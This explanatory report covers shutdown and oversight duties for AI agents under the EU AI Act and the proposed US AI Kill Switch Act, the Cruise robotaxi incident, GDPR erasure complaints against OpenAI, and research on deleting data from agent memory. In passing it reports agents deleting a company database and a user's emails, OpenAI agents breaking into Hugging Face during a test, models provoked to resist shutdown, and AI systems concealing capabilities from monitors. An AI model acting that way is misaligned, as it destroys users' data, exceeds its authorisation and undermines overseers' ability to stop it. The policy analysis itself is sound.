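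The power to reverse an output raises a similar problem. An overseer can reverse a recommendation on a screen by deciding otherwise, but whether a tool call that has already run can be reversed depends on what it did. Article 14 does not restrict systems to reversible actions.

The article requires overseers to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Companies must build safeguards into the system only where this is technically feasible, and can leave other measures to the customer. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

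The provider, which supplies the system, must make it possible to stop, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must make sure somebody can stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a person who can see the problem and reach the stop button may not be allowed to press it. OpenAI had to clarify its rules on this after the summer.

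Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no category for agents as such. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) start from whether something is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. A system can then be high-risk either because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational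 training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

An agent that selects job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that writes software or tidies an inbox usually would not. Article 14 probably would not have covered the agents that deleted PocketOS's database and Summer Yue's emails, even though a reliable stop or a restriction on deletion would have helped in both cases.

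According to Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the draft guidelines, so a company cannot take a hiring agent out of the high-risk class by having a manager approve each decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the guidelines also count several AI systems as one if their outputs influence one another's decisions. If one agent collects information about applicants and passes it to another program that ranks them, both are part of a single high-risk system. Stopping only the ranking program would leave the other agent collecting data, so it would be hard to say that the system had been halted.

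None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but amendments postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Other parts of the Act, such as its transparency rules, started to apply this August.

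### How a robotaxi's safe stop injured a pedestrian

Engineers of driverless cars have long had to decide what a vehicle should do when it can't carry on. They aim for what they call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. After a collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a manoeuvre meant to reach that condition went badly wrong.

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In a filing with a California regulator, Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the robotaxi braked just before it hit the woman at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again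 and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before its final stop.

The robotaxi dragged the woman because, after its first stop, the software moved it toward a better place to stop. The robotaxi had different responses for different collisions, including an emergency stop and a less drastic move to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. It therefore classified the crash as a side impact and chose the move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing the spot as a place to stop.

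The robotaxi still had not recognised that a person was underneath it. It stopped again only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise as saying that the car could try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

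Stopping in place can also be unsafe. Robotaxis that stopped in the road had blocked traffic and hindered emergency services in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced Cruise's design. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. When rescuers arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car still until they had freed the woman.

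Halting a software agent involves a similar choice. The equivalent of pulling over is an automatic clean-up, such as a script that reverses everything the agent has done. If the shop's records wrongly showed that the 18th refund had gone through, the script would charge that customer €25 for money they never received. It would be safer for the harness to stop new tool calls first, keep the log and have a person check the doubtful cases before any clean-up starts. But checking takes time, and a script that immediately tells guests about a cancelled meeting may do more good than one that waits. A provider that has to specify a safe state for Article 14 will have to choose separately for each kind of task.

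### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14. The U.S. House record shows that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI developers to maintain a way to shut their models down. By October 5, it had at least eleven co-sponsors, two of them Republicans, but had not received a roll-call vote, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

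A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), stamped July 13 and posted on Lieu's website, would apply to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

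The revenue threshold exempts small companies but also delays coverage of fast-growing ones. A developer that released a powerful model in January and earned billions from it would not meet the threshold until the following year.

Companies above the thresholds would have to be able to stop running the model, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for cases where there is credible evidence of risk:

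- slowing the model down, or limiting access or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version

Lieu's office describes the ability to slow a model down as a requirement, but under the draft the Secretary would only have to consider it. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

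The draft would allow a shutdown order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no damage and include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of the system's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, which the draft defines as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

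That last category is broad. One example in the draft is a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context". If a small business's live database counts as such a context, the developer might have to report a case like the PocketOS deletion. With a narrower definition, the government would not have to sort through reports of ordinary mistakes.

The Secretary would issue the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The required action must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the government would check. The draft sets these deadlines:

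| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary decides on the request | 5 days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so either fine could exceed that income. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut down. The Secretary could still ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

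### The incidents that the sponsors cite

Lieu and Moran cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when they introduced the bill. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu claims in its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack. The draft is dated July 13, three days before the attack was publicly disclosed, so its drafters could hardly have had the attack in mind when they wrote the definitions.

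Under that draft, the attack would probably not count as a covered incident, because such an incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The government could argue that breaking into another company's computers was no longer part of the test. The draft's definition of red-teaming supports that argument, since it says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but the draft does not define "other structured testing".

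A second restriction in the draft may exclude systems that a company does not offer to others. OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model it was running internally. Under a strict reading, a company is responsible only for a system that it offers to others and earns money from, which would exclude that model. Under a wider reading, a company that qualifies because of one product must be able to shut down all its large models. The wording allows both readings, so this restriction is less clear than the one for tests.

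Researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, as Palisade Research did. Developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every case of resistance as an incident, which is a good reason to exempt tests. An exemption for whatever stays inside the test environment would protect this research and still let the government act when an agent gets out.

The announcement's other example also fits the draft poorly. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce resorted to export rules to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because the models were so skilled at hacking. But the draft does not list a dangerous ability as a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have used it to order the models shut down unless they had also done something on the list. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the bill's supporters, praises it for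 letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe. In the draft, a credible risk is relevant to the graduated measures a company may have to prepare, but the Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident has happened.

### Noticing the problem and disrupting customers

The sponsors' strongest argument is that officials should not have to search for a law that lets them act if a widely used model starts causing serious harm. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, adds that control would help the industry, because customers would trust developers who can shut down their agents. Neither argument depends on models rebelling, since a faulty model can also do great harm.

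But an order is useful only once somebody has noticed the problem, and the draft does not require companies to monitor their models. During the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a company that monitored its agents less closely would have fewer incidents to report. The EU's rules deal with this better, at least as written, because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems.

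Shutting down a model also affects everyone who relies on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity. Thousands of companies may be running agents on the same model when an order arrives, and each could be left unsure whether its payments went through. The draft requires the developer to notify users, but not before the shutdown takes effect, and it has no equivalent to the safe state in Article 14. Moving customers to an earlier version could limit the disruption if that version does not have the same fault.

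Officials could also misuse the power, for instance to pressure a company for political reasons. The requirements of proportionality, consultation and a report to Congress offer some protection. However, the draft sets no end date for an order, and the first appeal goes to the department that issued it. If the Secretary does not respond, the company has to wait for a court while its product stays offline. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it would keep the emergency power and make it harder to abuse.

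The power is also limited in practice, because a developer that publishes a model for download can't shut down copies running on computers it doesn't control. The Secretary would have to consider how developers make their models available when updating the definitions, but the draft does not explain how anyone would stop downloaded copies.

### Practising a shutdown

The draft would require companies to maintain a shutdown mechanism but not to demonstrate that it works, so a company could comply and still discover in an emergency that its mechanism fails. The government would check only after issuing an order. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during an actual incident in September. Under this clause, a company in the same position could avoid a fine by repairing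 the mechanism in that time.

Cruise's response to the collision suggests why practice matters. The company had written instructions for major incidents, but at least one employee told investigators that staff abandoned the instructions because they were "too manually intensive". Cruise first classified the collision as minor and did not raise it to the highest level until two hours later. Remote staff had connected to the car while it was still dragging the woman, but Cruise's crisis team did not work out what had happened until early the next morning. By then, senior staff had spent hours trying to correct press reports that left out the other driver.

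Koopman recommends that companies practise their crisis response regularly and write down who must pass which information to whom. He also recommends a stand-down after a severe incident, taking the whole fleet out of service while engineers look for the cause. Cruise's chief executive decided against one because he considered the collision extremely rare. The company kept its driverless cars on the road in California for 22 days after the collision, until the state suspended its permit on October 24.

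Koopman's argument rests on one case and on reports that do not mention any practice drills. This evidence does not prove that Cruise's staff had never trained, or that training would have helped. Still, a drill directly tests whether people can carry out a plan under pressure.

In a stand-down drill, a company that runs AI agents would stop every agent that uses a given model, without warning the staff on duty. The company could measure how long the staff took to decide, whether every copy of the model stopped, and how many tasks ended in an uncertain state. It could start with agents working on copies of real systems, so that no customer lost a payment. Such a drill might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September. It would also have tested the people involved, who in June had seen suspicious activity and let the run continue.

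## What data-protection law asks of a model trained on personal data

A model keeps what it learned about real people during training even after the agent that uses it is shut down. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase personal data about them. It took effect in 2018 and suits records that somebody can look up and delete. Two complaints against OpenAI by the Austrian privacy group noyb test how the law applies to a language model.

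### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

noyb filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on April 29, 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI had told him it could not correct it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) explains that OpenAI offered only to block answers to prompts such as his name, which would also have blocked everything else about him.

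Schrems had also asked OpenAI what data it held about him and where that data came from, but did not get a full answer. noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, make the company answer Schrems's request and fine it.

The complaint of March 20, 2025, concerns a more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he feared somebody might read and believe the story.

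noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, notice of that restriction to everyone who received the output, and a fine. OpenAI had sent Holmen a standard reply. It has since added web search to ChatGPT, which noyb accepts may make the story less likely to reappear. But the false data may still be in the model, noyb told the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025).

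That is hard to establish, because OpenAI probably never held a record of the murders. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen explain that a model that makes something up is generating new information, not repeating an error from its training data. Even if OpenAI removed every mention of Holmen from the training data, the next model might invent a different story about him. Fine-tuning might correct the answer to his question but not to a rewording of it. Meyerdierks and Jansen also think that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional, and ChatGPT presented the murders as fact.

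### Where the complaints stand

Both cases are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its European base, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. noyb had argued that Norway could act alone because OpenAI makes its decisions about the model in San Francisco, but the Irish commission was in charge of the Norwegian case by June 30, 2025.

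The Schrems complaint took a similar route. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to settle the case, then decided in September 2024 that it was not for Austria alone to handle. The last entry in the log is from January 2025, when the Irish commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. The case was still pending in late October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, and noyb listed the Holmen case as pending in late November.

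Few other decisions clarify what the law requires. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that no other European authority has issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

In 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models, then complained to the Dutch authority about the answer. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said that its training data does not link information to identities and has no index of people. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but not for every passage that mentions someone. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter the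 person's verified data out of future training runs.

The commission closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last message, so it never ruled on whether this was enough. Filtering the data for future training runs does not change existing models. Email addresses are also a poor way to find people in web text, because an article may give someone's name, employer and illness but not their email address.

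Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws when it trained its models, partly because ChatGPT users could not access, correct or delete the personal data involved. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI has retired the models in question and now masks names and phone numbers in its training data. OpenAI also agreed to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. Retiring a model removes whatever was in it, but this is practical only when a replacement is ready.

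### When a company has to erase data

Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten, requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data without undue delay on any of these grounds:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected it.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the organisation has no overriding legitimate reason to continue.
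- It has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- It collected the data from a child through an online service.

The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. People whose data a company scraped from the web never gave consent that they could withdraw, so the grounds of objection and unlawful use matter most for them.

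Article 17 also has exceptions, which let an organisation keep data as far as it needs it for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation under EU or national law, public health, certain archiving and research, or legal claims. Freedom of information is a stronger argument for keeping data about Schrems, a public figure, than about Holmen, although neither man asked OpenAI to suppress anything true. Article 16, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, fits false statements better. noyb based the Holmen complaint on the more general principle in Article 5 that personal data must be accurate.

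If a company erases, corrects or restricts data, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A bank that corrects a customer's record can usually look up who received the old one. For a chatbot, the recipients might include every user who asked about Holmen and read that he was a murderer. To find them, OpenAI would have to search other people's conversations for his name, which would intrude on their privacy. Companies that have built products on the model are easier to notify, but being notified does not mean they know how to correct their copies or outputs.

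The law also gives some support to OpenAI's point about the missing index. Under Article 11, most of these rights do not apply if an organisation can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that makes this possible. Holmen could supply his name, home town and the exact question he asked, which is enough to find the false answer but not the parameters (the numbers set in training) that produced it.

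### Does a trained model contain personal data?

All these duties apply to personal data, so OpenAI has to erase something from a model only if the model contains some. The training text clearly does, but the trained model consists of billions of parameters, and no single parameter records a fact such as a person's birthday.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and adjusts the model's parameters to capture how tokens relate to one another across all the training text. On this view, no parameter carries information about an individual, so storing a model is not processing personal data. People could still demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they could not demand changes to the model.

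Models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, which weakens this argument. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one with a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Hamburg's paper acknowledges that such attacks exist but questions whether they prove storage, partly because they can take disproportionate effort. But a compressed file also looks nothing like the original data, and it is still understood to hold that data if a program can extract it.

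The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous, but only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that somebody might reasonably use, and judge each model from evidence such as how the developer selected the training data and how well the model withstood attempts at extraction.

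The Board gives no numerical threshold, and one would be hard to choose. Suppose a model outputs a person's private phone number in one out of 1,000 answers to a particular question. An ordinary user who asks once will almost certainly not see it, but an attacker who uses a program to ask 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The attacker may not know which answer is right, but a number that comes up repeatedly would be a good guess. A developer's tests therefore need to cover repeated and deliberate attempts as well as normal use.

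California settled the question differently with AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025 and amended the state's privacy act so that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The test is whether the system can produce the information, and the wording sets no minimum likelihood that it will.

| Position | Does the model contain personal data? | What a person can ask for |
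|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's authority (2024) | No | Access, correction or erasure for inputs and outputs, but no change to the model |
| European Data Protection Board (2024) | Yes, unless extraction is very unlikely | The GDPR's rights can apply to the model itself |
| California's AB 1008 (2025) | It can, if the system is capable of outputting it | Deletion of information that the company collected from the person |

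California's law is narrower than its definition of personal information suggests. The right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information. A Californian who typed medical details into a chatbot has a good claim to deletion if the company trained on the chat, but may have none if the company took the details from a public website. AB 1008 also does not specify what a company must do to delete information from a model.

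The Board's approach seems the soundest of the three, because it depends on what people can get out of a model. But the test is hard to apply. Holmen could not test ChatGPT's model himself, and authorities with hundreds of other cases will struggle to test every new version. The test also concerns people whose data was in the training set, so it suits cases where a model leaks someone's phone number better than cases where it falsely says someone committed murder.

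### If the training was unlawful

A company needs a legal basis to use personal data. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that they have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and judge that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In its opinion, the Board accepts that this can justify training a model, but only after an assessment of each case.

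The Board distinguishes three situations in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the developer itself uses the model and the model still contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If another company uses such a model, it should have checked beforehand whether the developer had trained it lawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original breach does not make its later use unlawful, although the GDPR still applies to any personal data that users enter.

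The second situation affects many organisations that have never trained a model. Statens It, the Danish government's IT agency, has published a legal memo about it for public bodies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

Authorities can fine a developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the training data that it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, the Board says they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Deleting a model would certainly remove one person's data, but it would also take the product away from everyone else, and authorities have to act proportionately. An order to delete ChatGPT's model over one wrong birthday therefore seems very unlikely. Such an order is more plausible where a developer built a whole dataset unlawfully. Developers are also researching unlearning, which aims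 to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

### Duties to keep data

A court order can prevent a company from deleting data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13, 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted evidence that users had obtained its articles through ChatGPT, and argued that these users might erase their chats.

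OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep chats that ordinary users had deleted, including users with no connection to the lawsuit. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and business customers with an agreement that OpenAI store nothing. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the court confirmed this in October. OpenAI resumed its normal deletions, but the chats it had already set aside stayed available for the case. Some users' deleted chats were therefore kept for months in a separate store.

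It is unclear whether the GDPR would have allowed this for Europeans. Its exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American court order does not qualify. The exception for legal claims fits better, but it allows a company to keep only what it needs for the claim, and most people's chats had nothing to do with newspaper articles.

European law also imposes duties to keep data. The EU AI Act will require the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other rules, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. An agent's log may record which applicant the agent rejected and why. The applicant might want the record erased, or might need it to challenge the decision.

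Backups create a similar conflict even when no court is involved. The backup that PocketOS restored held its customers' reservations, so if a renter had asked for erasure shortly before the incident, the restoration could have brought the record back. A company that restores an old backup has to repeat the deletions it has made since that backup was created, so it needs a list of them. That list should hold as little information about each person as possible.

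### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the changes are not law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed its negotiating position on October 21. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that, once it does, Parliament and the Council must agree a text with the Commission. A separate part of the package, on AI rules, passed in June.

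A new Article 88 bis would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. According to The Paypers, noyb reads this as presuming that companies have an interest that overrides people's rights, even for chats from decades ago. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) describes a smaller change, in which a company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The essay warns that lawmakers would decide part of the test in advance for every kind of AI, which could influence the rest of the test.

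On that narrower reading, Article 17 would still apply, but a person seeking erasure because a company trained on their data unlawfully would face a stronger defence. People could still object to the use of their data, since the Council's text refers to the right to object. Critics of the text point out that this right already exists.

The Council would also add an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the same data could be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. If authorities applied this reasoning to models, a developer that still has the training data might owe duties that a customer running the same model does not.

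People may find it harder to learn what data a company holds about them. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse some access requests that serve purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Lewis Silkin says the Council's version targets requests made with "an abusive intention", such as a flood of identical requests meant only to harm the company.

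### What the Irish regulator wants from companies with agents

Agents increase the privacy risk because people connect them to their email and messages. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) describes talks with several global technology companies, some of which had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. Those companies have now promised not to, and the commission says such training breaches the GDPR.

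The commission is concerned about how much private data an agent can reach, including data about people who never chose to use one. When Summer Yue gave OpenClaw access to her inbox, the agent could also read messages from other people, who had no way of knowing this and, unlike Yue, could not disconnect it. If a company trained a model on those messages, the senders would be unlikely to object or ask for erasure, because they would not know their messages had been used.

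The commission has also told the companies not to train on sensitive data, such as health records, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have promised not to use such data, and talks with others continue. The commission has not named the companies or published their promises, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies are keeping them.

The commission also reminds people that they have a right to opt out of model training and encourages them to read companies' policies to find out how. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of five years of supervising AI, likewise has a section on the right to object but none on erasure. This emphasis is practical because a company can leave a message out of its training data far more easily than it can remove the message's influence from a finished model. But opting out doesn't undo earlier training, and the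 December statement covers only training. An agent may still save a friend's address or diagnosis in its own files and read it again during the next task, even if none of its data is ever used to train a model.

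## Removing one person's data from a model and from an agent's memory

Suppose a customer complains to an online shop's AI agent that the shop charged her twice for one order. She adds that the courier left the parcel in the rain while she was in hospital for a knee operation. The agent refunds her €25 and emails the courier company about the parcel and her hospital stay. It also saves a note that she is recovering from surgery and prefers calls after 4 pm. Months later, the shop trains a model on old customer complaints. The customer then asks the shop to erase her data, as the law entitles her to do.

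By now her data may be in eight places:

| Place | What it holds | Can the shop delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation record | Her messages and the agent's replies | Yes, by looking up her customer number |
| Agent memory | The note about her surgery and phone calls | Yes, if the note is linked to her |
| Search index of the memory | A numerical version of the note, used to find it by meaning | Yes, if the shop's software removes it along with the note |
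| Summaries | A weekly report that mentions her case | Partly; the shop has to know which summaries drew on her record |
| Action log | The refund, its date and its idempotency key | Partly; the shop may need proof of the payment |
| Checkpoints and backups | Older copies of everything above | Partly; removing one person from a saved copy is often impractical |
| Sent emails | Her name and her stay in hospital | No; the shop can only ask the courier company to delete its copy |
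| The trained model | Whatever its parameters absorbed from her complaint | Not without retraining, which is usually too expensive |

Even the simple cases take some programming. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that Mem0, software that gives agents a long-term memory, leaves the application to keep deletions consistent. The shop's programmers therefore have to make sure deleting the note also deletes its index entry.

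An agent can also spread data further than its task requires. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) had Google's Gemini send emails on behalf of an invented user. They had given it 83 personal details in earlier conversations. Gemini included 59 of these at least once in the emails, although the conversations about the emails did not contain those details.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, uses the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while another still reveals the data. For example, an old address may pass from a record into a profile summary and from there into a stored answer. Deleting the record would then leave the address in the summary and the answer.

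### Deleted records that survive in summaries

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a deleted message an agent can still reproduce. They gave an agent a message containing an invented secret code, built a summary of its memory and then deleted the message. A second copy of the agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked one direct question, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the deleted code in about two thirds of cases, while the copy that had never received the code gave it in none.

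The summary in this test repeated the original text word for word, which makes recovery easy. But three models still reconstructed a code in 62% to 99% of cases when the researchers kept only its three parts, in separate records, with a public rule for joining them.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion tests on 50 chat histories that a model had summarized. Deleting only the original message left an invented secret recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, roughly the same as deleting nothing. Removing the summary's copy, or blacking out the secret in it, reduced the rate to zero. The paper also reports zero for rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, but Xu and colleagues' survey gives 10% to 11% for what appears to be the same experiment, possibly because it relies on an earlier version of the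 paper. Until this discrepancy is resolved, deleting the affected summary is safer than rewriting it.

To find that summary, the harness needs a record of which messages went into it. In Saleh and colleagues' test, this record was complete, and rebuilding the affected summaries prevented any recovery of the deleted data in the settings tested. But following links between records doesn't find everything. *MemLeak* (2026) tested agents that remember both text and images, and following the links cut leakage after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. Having a second model scan the remaining images for related content cut it to 2.0%, but that model flagged 21% of those images for removal. The user would have lost many pictures to prevent a few dozen leaks.

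Sometimes a reader can infer a deleted fact even though no surviving record states it. For example, if the customer's later messages mention crutches, a physiotherapist and a delivery that must not involve stairs, they can work out that she had an operation. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 invented secrets into long conversations, each secret supported by eight such clues. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret, a model given the remaining clues could still work it out in 85% to 99% of cases.

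They then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from a list of twenty that the memory's own search had found. The secret remained recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases, often because the search had not found the right messages, although five well-chosen deletions would always have been enough. The test is harsh because it gives the model trying to recover the secret exactly the evidence it needs. Recovery was lower when agents used their ordinary search. But an agent that fails to answer may have searched badly, and it may still find the secret when asked another question.

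Commercial assistants also reveal data after users delete it. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues told five assistants about two invented users, deleted all stored memories and chats, and then asked about them. The details were unusual, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The average rate at which the assistants still revealed details across the tests was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude.

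The causes are unknown because outsiders cannot inspect these systems. Copilot's rate for direct questions was 23.8% after one style of conversation and 1.9% after another, so two users per assistant are too few for a reliable ranking. The audit also found that direct questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the users' memory page did, and people cannot ask a company to delete a particular note they do not know exists.

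### Why a model has no record to delete

During training, software shows a model one small batch of text after another and adjusts its parameters a little each time. In simplified form, each step is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* *g*(*θ*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

where *θ*ₜ stands for all the parameters before the step, *x*ₜ for the batch, *g* for the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest, and *η* for the size of the step. The customer's complaint changes a very large number of parameters slightly, and thousands of other complaints change the same parameters.

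Even if the shop had saved the exact adjustment her complaint caused, subtracting it would not remove the complaint's full effect. Each later adjustment depended on the parameters at that moment, so the complaint slightly changed all of them too. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which Jarin and colleagues quote, warns that erasure may not be possible without retraining the model or deleting it.

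### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the data. The obvious way to do this is to delete the person's data and retrain the model on everything else. For a large model, that means repeating weeks or months of computing to remove one person's data.

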